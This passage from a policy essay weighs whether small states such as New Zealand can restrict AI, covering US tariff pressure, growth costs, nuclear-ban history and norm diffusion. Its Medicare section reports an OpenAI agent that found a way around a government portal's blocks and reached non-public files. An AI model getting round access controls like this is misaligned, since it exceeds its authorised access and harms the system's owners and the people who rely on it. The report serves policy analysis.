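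New Zealand gained little from the concession. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on New Zealand goods to 15 percent, which officials privately called an "unwelcome surprise", according to documents released to RNZ (2025). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, attributed the increase to New Zealand's trade surplus, according to a statement on the website of AmCham New Zealand, a business group. In July 2026 the United States announced a new tariff of 12.5 percent after an investigation into forced labor. Trade minister Todd McClay called the investigation "a legal pretext for broad tariffs" (Xinhua's *New Zealand trade minister says new U.S. tariffs "very disappointing"* (2026)). Keeping the tax might have led to something worse, but a government that expects tariffs anyway has less reason to give in to the next threat.

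The cause is much clearer in Canada. Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital tax on June 27, 2025. Ottawa withdrew the tax two days later, just before companies owed their first payments, and said it was doing so in anticipation of a trade deal. The Journal's *White House says Canada 'caved' on digital services tax* reports that the companies would have paid several billion dollars. The White House had an obvious interest in claiming a victory, but the dates and Ottawa's explanation support its claim. Canada had much more to lose than New Zealand because it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, compared with roughly an eighth for New Zealand.

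### Threats, visa bans and trade agreements

The European Union has faced harsher threats and kept most of its rules. In December 2025 Greer's office warned that the United States would use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU kept restricting American service companies. It named European companies that might suffer, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The United States also imposed travel restrictions on several Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that observers saw the travel restrictions as retaliation, and that the European Commission defended its rules as fair and nondiscriminatory.

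The EU signaled in 2025 that it would simplify some data protection rules, which TechRadar links to the EU's wish to encourage AI development. American pressure may have strengthened the case for the change without being the reason for it.

A US visa ban could matter more to a small state than to the EU. It targets a named person, has almost no downside for the United States, and might make the next regulator cautious. A country with only a handful of officials who understand AI would notice the effect quickly.

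Trump went further on June 26, 2026, when he threatened a 100 percent tariff over digital services taxes. The South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026) describes a threat to any country with such a tax, while Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* limits it to EU members planning new ones.

Trade agreements are a quieter and probably more lasting form of pressure. Rudnitzki, Pradipta and colleagues (2026), in *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation*, found digital trade clauses in American deals or frameworks with at least ten countries by the end of 2025. Indonesia accepted several such commitments in a July 2025 deal that cut the American tariff on its goods from 32 to 19 percent. Thailand, South Korea, Cambodia and Malaysia promised not to adopt "discriminatory" measures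 against American digital services. Global Trade Alert counts seven agreements that forbid discriminatory digital taxes, including those with Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala.

A rule on frontier models would be easy to challenge under a non-discrimination clause. Burcu Kilic, a trade specialist at a Canadian think tank, told Rudnitzki and colleagues that a law on search engines applies in practice only to American companies, so Washington can call it discriminatory. Washington could say the same of a law on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since most of the companies it would cover are American. Malaysia's negotiators seem to have seen the problem. They added a footnote preserving the country's right to regulate in the public interest, but the copy on the White House website doesn't include it.

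The industry group CCIA, which had asked Washington to act against digital rules in 23 countries, denies a consistent link between tariff talks and delays in regulation. CCIA has an interest in denying the link, but some of the dates support its claim. Indonesia missed its 2024 deadline to appoint a data protection authority before the tariff talks began. Malaysia exempted Amazon, Microsoft and Google from parts of its cybersecurity law in January 2025, also before the tariffs. The deals may have done more to lock in these retreats than to cause them.

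India is a similar case. It ended one digital levy in August 2024 and another in April 2025, and observers saw the second move as a response to American complaints, according to Mint's *US says India committed to negotiate on digital trade rules*. In February 2026 the White House announced in a fact sheet that India would remove its digital taxes under a new trade pact. Two days later it deleted that sentence, leaving only a promise to negotiate, as The Indian Express' *‘Digital trade has not kept pace with technology’* (2026) reports. White House fact sheets are therefore poor evidence of what other governments have conceded.

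### Pressure over AI rules in 2026

None of these disputes was mainly about an AI law. The closest case was an American-led statement on AI that 35 countries signed on June 25, 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who presented it, said the future of AI "will not be determined by who regulates first", according to Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

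MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is milder. The signatories "aim to champion" a regulatory environment that favors growth, and there is no penalty for a country that later passes a strict law. The statement is closer to Bloomington's resolution than to a trade agreement, although an American negotiator could still remind a signatory of it.

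The United States does not seem to have imposed a tariff or visa ban on any country specifically for an AI law, but that may change. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the act burdens American companies most because they are the main suppliers of AI to Europe. She warns that the cost could weaken the American lead over China. Critics of digital taxes made the same argument, but without the national security claim.

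### What the United States had at stake

Governments have also restricted digital services without any known penalty. The outcomes look less random next to the American interest in each dispute.

| Dispute | American interest | What Washington did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's digital tax, 2025 | About NZ$100 million a year | Made a general tariff threat | Dropped the bill |
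| Canada's digital tax, 2025 | A first payment of several billion dollars | Broke off trade talks | Withdrew the tax |
| EU digital rules, 2025–26 | Large fines on Apple, Google and Microsoft | Threatened fees and tariffs; restricted Breton's travel | Kept its main rules |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | Four weeks of one company's Italian business | Nothing publicly known | Lifted the order after OpenAI made changes |
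| Italy's order against DeepSeek, 2025 | None, since DeepSeek is Chinese | Nothing publicly known | Kept the order |

The Italian cases offer a small state only a little reassurance. The ChatGPT order lasted a month and was issued under President Biden, who was far less inclined to use tariffs than President Trump. The US government had no reason to defend DeepSeek, which competes with American companies. China doesn't appear to have punished Italy either.

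Britain kept its 2 percent digital tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, and the EU has also kept its freedom to levy such taxes, according to Financial Express' *India to commit zero tax on digital services in trade pact*. South Korea promised not to discriminate against American digital services and still brought its AI law into force in January 2026. These are all large economies, so their experience is weak evidence of what a country of five million would risk.

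New Zealand's tax was tiny compared with Google's revenue. If Washington cared about it at all, it was probably because other countries might copy it, as Shultz had feared with the port ban. An AI rule that costs developers almost nothing could provoke the same reaction if it looked easy to copy.

### Would a restricting state lose access first?

In June 2026, B2B News' *Audit your AI stack before Washington does it for you* warned New Zealand companies that the US government was about to demand early access to powerful models, and that foreign customers might then have to wait while American agencies and contractors went first. The article described the government's review of models as a requirement.

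Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the order as authority for a mandatory license. On May 21, Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

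The order lets the government help developers choose which partners get a model early. It does not mention foreign customers or their countries' laws, and New Zealand's priority for early access is undefined. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes the administration as shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In such a system, an official who resented a country's AI law could quietly lower that country's priority.

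Rules on chips are more explicit, and they concern China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing some advanced chip exports to China case by case. Exporters must show who will use the chips remotely, how the buyer protects the chips, and that American customers have enough supply. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists no condition about a buyer country's own AI rules. Since November, data centers anywhere have needed an American license to rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*.

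A country that worked closely with China would therefore be more likely to lose access than one that passed a strict AI law. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to both the American coalition, Pax Silica, and a rival Chinese one (NDTV's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Competition With China*). The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or whether Washington would send it. The EU, which has the best-known AI law, joined Pax Silica in June, and South Korea is also a member.

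The United States also wants customers for its AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, American officials promoted AI exports and rejected global governance of AI in favor of national "sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). By July, companies had submitted 78 applications for government support to export complete packages of AI hardware and software (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026). Cutting off a friendly country over a disclosure rule would work against that export program.

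A state that restricts AI is more likely to lose a service because the developer decides to leave than because Washington orders it to. The state's fallback would then be Chinese open-weight models, which have improved quickly. But relying on them could raise concerns among American officials about the state's geopolitical alignment, and Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models.

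### How much growth would a ban cost?

Estimates of AI's effect on output vary widely. When New Zealand's government launched its AI strategy in July 2025, it cited an estimate of NZ$76 billion added to the economy by 2038, more than 15 percent of GDP. The estimate came from a study by Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture, which both sell AI services. Lensen (2025), in *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, doubted that such claims could be justified. The government was offering companies no new money, and universities were cutting courses.

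Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the best-known low estimates in 2024. He reasoned in steps:

1. AI could affect about 20 percent of the work tasks in the American economy.
2. Companies could profitably use it for about 23 percent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent on average.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

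If the same held for New Zealand, whose economy produces about NZ$430 billion a year, the annual gain would reach just under NZ$3 billion after ten years, a small fraction of the Microsoft figure.

Acemoglu's number may well be too low now. It rests on experiments with chatbots from around 2023, and AI systems have since taken on much longer and harder tasks. It also counts savings on existing work but leaves out new products. The Microsoft figure may well be too high, because it depends on businesses adopting AI quickly and turning the time they save into extra output.

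A typical restriction would cost less than either number. A ban on election deepfakes would reduce output by almost nothing, and Lensen thinks New Zealand could copy the EU's risk-based rules without much harm to productivity. Even blocking a popular product may cost little if others remain. Italian developers' output recovered fairly quickly after ChatGPT became unavailable there in 2023. A country would lose nearly the full gain only if it banned general-purpose models altogether and people obeyed.

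For a ban that broad, lost growth would probably outweigh retaliation. New Zealand sells about NZ$9 billion of goods a year to the United States, so the five-point tariff increase in August 2025 would cost at most about NZ$450 million a year in duties, part of which American importers would bear. Lost growth, on Acemoglu's cautious estimate, would be roughly six times that. A narrow rule, such as a duty to report incidents, would have an economic cost close to zero, so any tariff would be the main expense.

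### Why AI is harder to refuse than a warship

When New Zealand refused a visit by the American warship USS Buchanan in 1985, its farms and hospitals lost nothing they needed for their work. A ban on AI would affect them more directly because AI is a general-purpose technology that most industries can use, like electricity or computers. Dairy companies could use it to plan deliveries and clinics to write up notes, and both would know what the ban kept them from using.

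The loss would also grow every year. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth in countries that use it, a country that refuses would be about 5 percent poorer after ten years than if it had used AI, and nearly 10 percent poorer after twenty. New Zealand's loss of naval exercises hurt its forces, but the harm didn't compound. Exporters would be hurt first, since their competitors in Australia or Ireland would still be using AI.

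A ban on data centers alone would cost much less, because residents and businesses could go on using models hosted abroad. New Zealand would lose construction work, some permanent jobs and any tax the operators paid. The US government might not object. In November 2026 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas, because he wanted them built in the United States.

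## Does a restriction in one place protect the people who live there?

A broad ban on AI could cost a country like New Zealand billions of dollars a year. How much protection its residents would get in return depends mostly on where a harm starts. A government has authority over the people, companies and buildings in its territory, but not over a hacker or a developer's computer on another continent.

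| Harm | What would help most | How far it protects residents |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, water use and grid strain from a data center | Refusing the permit, or attaching conditions to it | Almost completely for noise; less for electricity bills, because a data center in the next county may use the same grid |
| Harmful use by local companies and agencies | Rules on how they may use AI | Well, if somebody enforces them |
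| Misuse by people abroad | Securing local computers; no ban at home helps | A ban gives almost no protection |
| A system acting beyond its developer's control | Duties on the developer to control its systems and report incidents | Earlier warning; prevention only if the developer changes what it does at home |

### Harms that start at home

Rules on how local agencies and businesses use AI can protect residents about as well as a refused permit protects them from noise. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government used automated calculations to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. In its *Final report*, an Australian Senate committee recommended that the government create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in public services and a body to monitor them, as a royal commission on Robodebt had proposed. The Attorney-General's Department lists such a framework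 for federal agencies among the government's AI plans, along with a review of consumer law that covers "surveillance pricing", in which a shop uses what it knows about customers to set their prices.

These rules don't need a foreign developer's cooperation, because an Australian minister can tell an Australian agency to stop. But it is hard to get a government to police itself. Robodebt ran for years even though it was already unlawful.

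### Attacks from abroad

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency said hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies, and that state-backed attackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster. Many of the warnings probably concerned attacks that didn't involve AI.

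None of these hackers needs an Australian account or an Australian data center. The defenses that work are routine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organizations to name an executive responsible for the risk and to accept that websites will sometimes go offline for urgent repairs.

A ban might even weaken cyber defences, although the evidence is mixed. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports official advice that agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". But in October 2026 the Australian government took several of its websites down for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has since said that Australia must be able to use AI to find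 such flaws before others do, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government that refused frontier models could still keep its software up to date, but it would rely on others to find the flaws.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) was running inside OpenAI, researching public spending on medicine. It got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and reached files that were not public. Prime Minister Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the blocks.

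The damage was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Ministers were angrier about how long they had to wait to hear about the breach. Most of these dates come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

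| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal |
| August 12 | By now OpenAI has recorded the breach, after searching its past training and test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
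| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 24 | Albanese announces it |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach, then at least 29 more to tell the Australians. A 15-day deadline like California's, counted from August 12, would have brought the email forward by two weeks. Within Australia, the news then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

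At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents and had notified over 100 organizations worldwide. Australian officials could not have done this search because the records belong to the company.

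The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. But at the hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with partial information, and said it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

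### What a ban would have changed

No domestic ban on AI services would have prevented the breach. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and did not depend on having customers in Australia. If Australia had blocked ChatGPT a year earlier, the portal would still have been on the public internet. Refusing data centers would not have helped either, because an agent can reach a public website from a computer in any country.

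The government could have prevented the breach by fixing or retiring the old portal. A 2024 audit found Services Australia only "partly effective" at managing cyber incidents (Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*). Marles said in November that the government's own review showed Australia had "really good" protections. The government has not released the full review, and its systems failed to detect this breach.

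On November 10 Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies would have to keep security controls at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. The announcement included no draft legislation, threshold or start date.

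The reporting duty is the most likely to work. It would cost little, and OpenAI told the hearing it would support one. An evaluation of the public version of ChatGPT would have missed this agent. The duty to keep controls during development would cover the agent and might have prevented the breach, but an Australian regulator would have trouble checking a training run in the United States. The regulator would also have no leverage over a developer that sells nothing in Australia. If Australia had banned OpenAI's products, OpenAI would have lost the market access that gives it a reason to obey these duties.

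The review also suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its AI model. It was unclear whether the June breach had broken any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. A new offence would settle that question for future cases. OpenAI is involved in building a large data center outside Sydney, so it may have property there from which a court could collect a fine.

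### New Zealand's exposure to nuclear war

New Zealand's port ban also gave its people only partial protection. Keeping out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships removed the risk of a nuclear accident aboard one in Auckland or Wellington harbor, and perhaps gave an enemy one less reason to attack those cities. The ban could not protect New Zealanders from the effects of a nuclear war fought elsewhere.

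In 1986 Lange announced a study of those effects. The government funded it with NZ$125,000 of the compensation France had paid for bombing the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland (*Compensation linked to 'nuclear winter' study*). The New Zealand Planning Council, a public advisory body, published the study's report, *New Zealand After Nuclear War*, in August 1987, two months after Parliament passed the nuclear-free Act. Green (2022), who led the study, summarized its findings in *Nuclear War*.

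Radiation was a minor danger. In the main scenario, a northern hemisphere war in which nobody attacked New Zealand, each person would receive about 2 rem (a unit of radiation dose) from fallout over 50 years, compared with about 10 rem from natural and other background sources. The population would probably have enough food even if temperatures fell by 3°C, because farms produced far more than New Zealanders ate.

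The main danger was the loss of trade. More than 80 percent of New Zealand's trade was with the northern hemisphere, and simple estimates suggested that losing it could cut employment by 40 to 50 percent. Nearly all medicines were imported, and without rationing most would run out in three to six months. The loss of insulin alone would kill more than 6,000 people with severe diabetes within a year, about five times as many as would die of cancers from the fallout. In a survey for the study, 46 percent of New Zealanders named fallout as the most serious consequence of a nuclear war, and only 4 percent named the loss of trade.

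New Zealand was exposed to nuclear war partly because Australia hosted three communications facilities that would be targets. If an attacker also set off a weapon high above eastern Australia, which the researchers thought unlikely, the electromagnetic pulse could wreck electrical equipment in New Zealand. A newspaper editorial, *Lets plan now* (1987), suggested that this risk might lead New Zealanders to push their leaders to promote the non-nuclear policy in Australia.

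New Zealand could have reduced the danger by itself, for example by stockpiling medicines and planning how to ration fuel. The study proposed a second phase to work on this, but officials started it and let it lapse. Green thinks the country has since become more vulnerable in several ways. Its only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022, and the country now depends on undersea cables and American computing companies for most of its communications. The ban did not cause this neglect. But a government may do more to protect its residents from a distant danger by stockpiling supplies such as insulin than by restricting ships.

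### Barnett's closing window

Some researchers think advanced AI could become a danger on the scale of nuclear war. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain its development if they came to believe this. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, help to build another model that could, or do either after modification.

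He argues that governments have a good chance of preventing a dangerous model from being trained but a poor chance of containing one that already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running it takes only a few. Governments could ban training above a computing threshold, gather chips into monitored data centers and inspect each other's sites. Once a dangerous model exists, even deleting it would not reassure a rival, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

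Barnett describes four ways in which governments could lose this option:

- Chips spread to so many places that nobody can track them.
- Better methods let developers train dangerous models on small or scattered sites.
- Somebody trains or releases a dangerous model before the restrictions begin.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible, because economies depend on AI, companies gain influence or major powers refuse inspections.

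He thinks governments could reverse a refusal of inspections, but that better training methods and an existing dangerous model are almost impossible to undo.

Better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 a year. In the earlier example, a 25-megawatt data center with 18,000 chips could reach California's threshold in about nine weeks. After three years of improvement at the slowest rate, about 670 chips drawing less than one megawatt could train an equally capable model in the same time. At the fastest rate, a single chip could do it. The estimates vary too widely to predict closely when a threshold would stop working, but they imply that it would need regular lowering.

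Barnett concludes that nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance, so governments should prepare early. He wants them to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require reports from developers and build trust between the United States and China. His ratings of what can be reversed are his own judgments, and a reader who thinks catastrophic models are unlikely or decades away will see less urgency.

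Barnett, who writes about the capacity of "major governments", holds that a catastrophically dangerous AI developed anywhere would threaten everyone. By this argument, a government that hosts no developer, such as New Zealand's, could ban every AI service and its people would be just as exposed to that threat.

Small countries could still make restraint harder for others, because their stocks of AI chips are growing quickly and researchers could move to places that refuse inspections. They may help most by registering large groups of chips, stopping smuggling and accepting inspections. A data center ban helps a little, because inspectors have less to check in a country with no large data centers. But a size cap that pushes companies toward many small sites works against Barnett's plan to keep chips in a few large ones, although a 25-megawatt building is still hard to hide.

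### Reasons to restrict AI anyway

A government can refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if the refusal protects nobody. Many New Zealanders felt this way about nuclear weapons, and it is a reply to the objection that a company will train its model elsewhere. The reply is less convincing if a state bars training runs while its ministries buy the models, because the state is still funding the developers. New Zealand's refusal was also partial, since the country stayed in the Five Eyes intelligence network. A partial refusal can still be sincere, but the people who bear its burdens should know that it is a moral position and does not protect them.

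Marles opposes refusing AI in Australia, saying that it "is not a technology that we can run away from" (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)). He is right that Australians would still face AI-assisted hacking if they stopped using AI. But that doesn't settle whether Australia should host the data centers that train frontier models, a question his government has reason to avoid because it wants the investment.

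The strongest reason for a local restriction is that it protects residents from local harms. This protection doesn't depend on other countries, and residents can see whether it works. But a council may mistake a data center ban for protection against AI in general. Blocking a data center near Sydney, for example, would have spared its neighbors the evening noise but still left the Medicare portal open.

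A government might also restrict AI early to gain experience before others need it. Australia's case shows the risk of waiting. It had relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains. In August 2025, Australians for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter rules, reported in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* that 80 percent of the experts surveyed thought Australia's measures against unauthorized actions by AI agents were inadequate. The breach came ten months later, and officials had to work out whom to tell while it was happening.

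Enforcing a rule gives officials useful experience only if they practice the right task. Staff who handle incident reports and test models will know more when a serious case arises, and other governments could learn from them. Seattle's permit office will learn about electrical loads, but not about how an AI agent behaves when a website refuses its request.

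## Do restrictions by one small government spread to others?

A ban in one small country leaves its people exposed to AI systems built elsewhere, so supporters of such bans often hope that other governments will copy them. Political scientists call the spread of a rule or standard of conduct from one government to others norm diffusion. It does happen, and a small country can start it. New Zealand let women vote in national elections in 1893, well before Britain and the United States. But governments that face the same problem often write similar rules without copying anyone, so it is hard to tell from the number of new laws alone whether a rule has spread.

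### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, such as states. They say norms develop in three stages. During emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments, usually against resistance, and many norms never get past this stage. During the cascade, governments adopt the norm quickly, often with little demand at home, because earlier adopters praise those who join and shame those who don't, and because leaders want their country to belong. During internalization, people stop arguing about the norm.

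The cascade starts at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, until 1930 to reach that point, when 20 states had granted women the vote. Another 48 did so in the next twenty years. Support for the ban on land mines grew much faster, from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December. Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens.

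It also matters whether the "critical states" join, meaning those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. Britain and France made land mines, so their support for a ban counted for more than that of a country that had never owned any. For a limit on training frontier models, the critical states are the United States and China, which host nearly all the developers. If a hundred other countries banned such training, the bans would affect few developers.

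Some norms also spread more easily because of their subject. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research finding that campaigns do best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to victim is short. A photograph of a child injured by a mine shows both the harm and its cause. The path from a training run to a catastrophe is long and disputed, so campaigners against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) have a harder job.

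### Four routes from one government to another

Governments also copy policies that carry no moral weight. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) traced antismoking rules through the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and tested four ways the rules could have spread.

| Route | Why a government adopts the policy | What the researchers looked for | A possible case with data centers |
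|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | It seems to have worked elsewhere | Wide adoption by other cities in the state | A council adopts a noise limit that ended complaints in another town |
| Competition | A neighbor's choice moves business or costs across the border | Economic effects on nearby cities | A town bans data centers because the next town's ban sends developers its way |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a government it admires | Adoption by the nearest larger city | A suburb passes a pause because Seattle did |
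| Coercion | A higher or stronger government changes its options | State laws that cover or preempt local ones | A state takes away the council's power to refuse |

They found evidence of all four. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Smaller cities relied more on imitation, while larger cities were better at learning. Coercion mostly stopped policies from spreading. The tobacco industry explicitly pursued state laws that barred stricter local rules, and some technology companies now similarly want Congress to preempt state AI laws.

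Shipan and Volden could not observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They considered this reasonable for smoking rules because few cities repealed them and health studies showed that they worked. The same measure would work poorly for the data center pauses of 2026. A council that passed a pause in August because of another council's vote in June could have learned how to win the vote, but not yet whether the pause did any good.

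### When similar laws are a coincidence

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, use the term "spurious diffusion" for a run of similar policies that governments chose independently under the same pressures. They model a government's choice with a short formula. In slightly simpler letters, a government changes its policy when

n × B − m × A > C ÷ p

A is the existing policy's value to the government, in votes and in meeting the government's own goals, if the policy works perfectly, and m is how well it works, from 0 to 1. B and n are the same quantities for the new policy. C is the cost of finding and introducing the new policy, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

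Suppose a council's zoning code is worth 4 to it (m × A), and a moratorium would be worth 10 if it worked perfectly. The council expects the moratorium to be half effective, so n × B is 5 and the expected gain is 1. If C is 0.6 and p is 0.5, the gain must exceed 1.2 (C / p), so the council does nothing. Then a neighboring town's moratorium goes well, and the council raises its estimate of effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.55. The expected gain is now 1.5, so the council adopts a moratorium.

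The council could also adopt a moratorium without any influence from the neighboring town. If a developer proposes a huge data center, the old zoning code might look inadequate and its value might fall from 4 to 3.5. The gain from a moratorium would again be 1.5, so the council would adopt one. An outsider would see the same ordinance in both cases. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared governments that learn from one another with governments that learn only from their own experience. They concluded that much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

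Better evidence of spread comes from details that the governments' shared problem does not explain. A town that acts before any developer has shown interest probably got the idea from somewhere else. Identical sentences, especially ones with the same mistake, point to a common text, as does a threshold that nobody can justify. Records of what officials read and whom they consulted also help, although officials may cite a famous example only to support a decision they had already made.

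### Was New Zealand's nuclear policy for export?

Lange often said that New Zealand's policy was not for export, but he also accepted invitations to join the international disarmament debate, according to Te Ara's *Nuclear-free 1980s*. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* claimed that he wanted the rest of the Pacific to follow his example. Heritage opposed the ban and had a reason to make it seem likely to spread. Both accounts could be true if Lange was willing to argue against nuclear weapons abroad but didn't press other governments to close their ports.

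American officials feared that other allies, especially Japan, would copy New Zealand, whatever Lange intended. *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives another reason for the American reaction. People could fairly easily work out from a ship's specifications whether it carried nuclear weapons. But the American refusal to say was useful to allied governments, which preferred not to have to confirm that American nuclear weapons were in their ports. New Zealand's insistence on an answer threatened this arrangement even if no other government passed a similar law.

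New Zealand's policy did not spread to other US allies as feared. *When Australia Defied US Nuclear Plans* (Consortium News, 2025) reports that every other American ally with a nuclear-free policy tolerated visits by nuclear-armed ships or aircraft in practice. Consortium News is sympathetic to the defiance it describes, but the Heritage Foundation, which opposed such defiance, also said that all other US allies granted port access. The United States had already made one exception, when Malcolm Fraser, Australia's prime minister until 1983, obtained a public exemption from its policy to "neither confirm nor deny" that ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. No other country ever got one. This weakens Shultz's argument that one exception would lead to many, although the severe treatment of New Zealand may partly explain why nobody else tried.

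#### Denmark's election over a letter to captains

Denmark looks like the best candidate for a country that followed New Zealand. On April 14, 1988, its parliament overrode the government's objections and told it to notify visiting warships that Denmark did not accept nuclear weapons on its territory, including its ports. But only the instruction to notify ships was new. The resolution described the ban itself as Danish policy for the past 30 years, so Denmark could not have taken it from New Zealand.

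The captains would not have had to answer, so the rule was much weaker than New Zealand's, under which the prime minister must judge each ship. *N.Z., Danish nuclear policies differ*, a newspaper article from July 1986, had pointed out the difference after Palmer claimed in a speech in Edinburgh that the two countries' policies were the same. The American embassy disagreed with him, and American warships had made 13 port visits to Denmark in 1985. Washington feared that other countries would follow New Zealand's example, but at that point New Zealand was citing Denmark as a precedent.

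Denmark's allies reacted strongly anyway. *The 1988 National Election*, an account on the nuclear weapons research site Nukestrat, describes their response using American diplomatic cables. Shultz issued a statement of deep concern "at the request of the Danish government", which wanted voters to see how serious the matter was. NATO moved a meeting of defense planners from the Danish town of Kolding to Brussels, and Britain and France postponed ship visits. Prime Minister Poul Schlüter called an election for May 10. Neither side won a clear mandate, but his right-wing camp stayed in power as a minority government.

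On June 7 the new government sent every embassy in Copenhagen a note restating the policy. Clearances for visiting ships would now say only that Denmark assumed they would follow Danish rules, without using the word "nuclear". According to the Los Angeles Times, Schlüter told foreign envoys that he would not enforce parliament's tightening of the ban. Britain's defense ministry told MPs that Royal Navy visits would continue under the old procedures (UK Parliament's *HC Deb 20 June 1988 vol 135 c431W*). In early July the USS Conyngham, a sister ship of the Buchanan, docked at Aalborg (Nukestrat's *USS Conyngham Visit to Aalborg, Denmark, July 1988*).

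New Zealand's example seems to have had little influence on Danish policy, but it may have increased the allies' alarm, because Washington had seen an ally close its ports three years earlier. If so, it made Denmark's restriction harder to pass.

#### The treaties of 1985 and 2017

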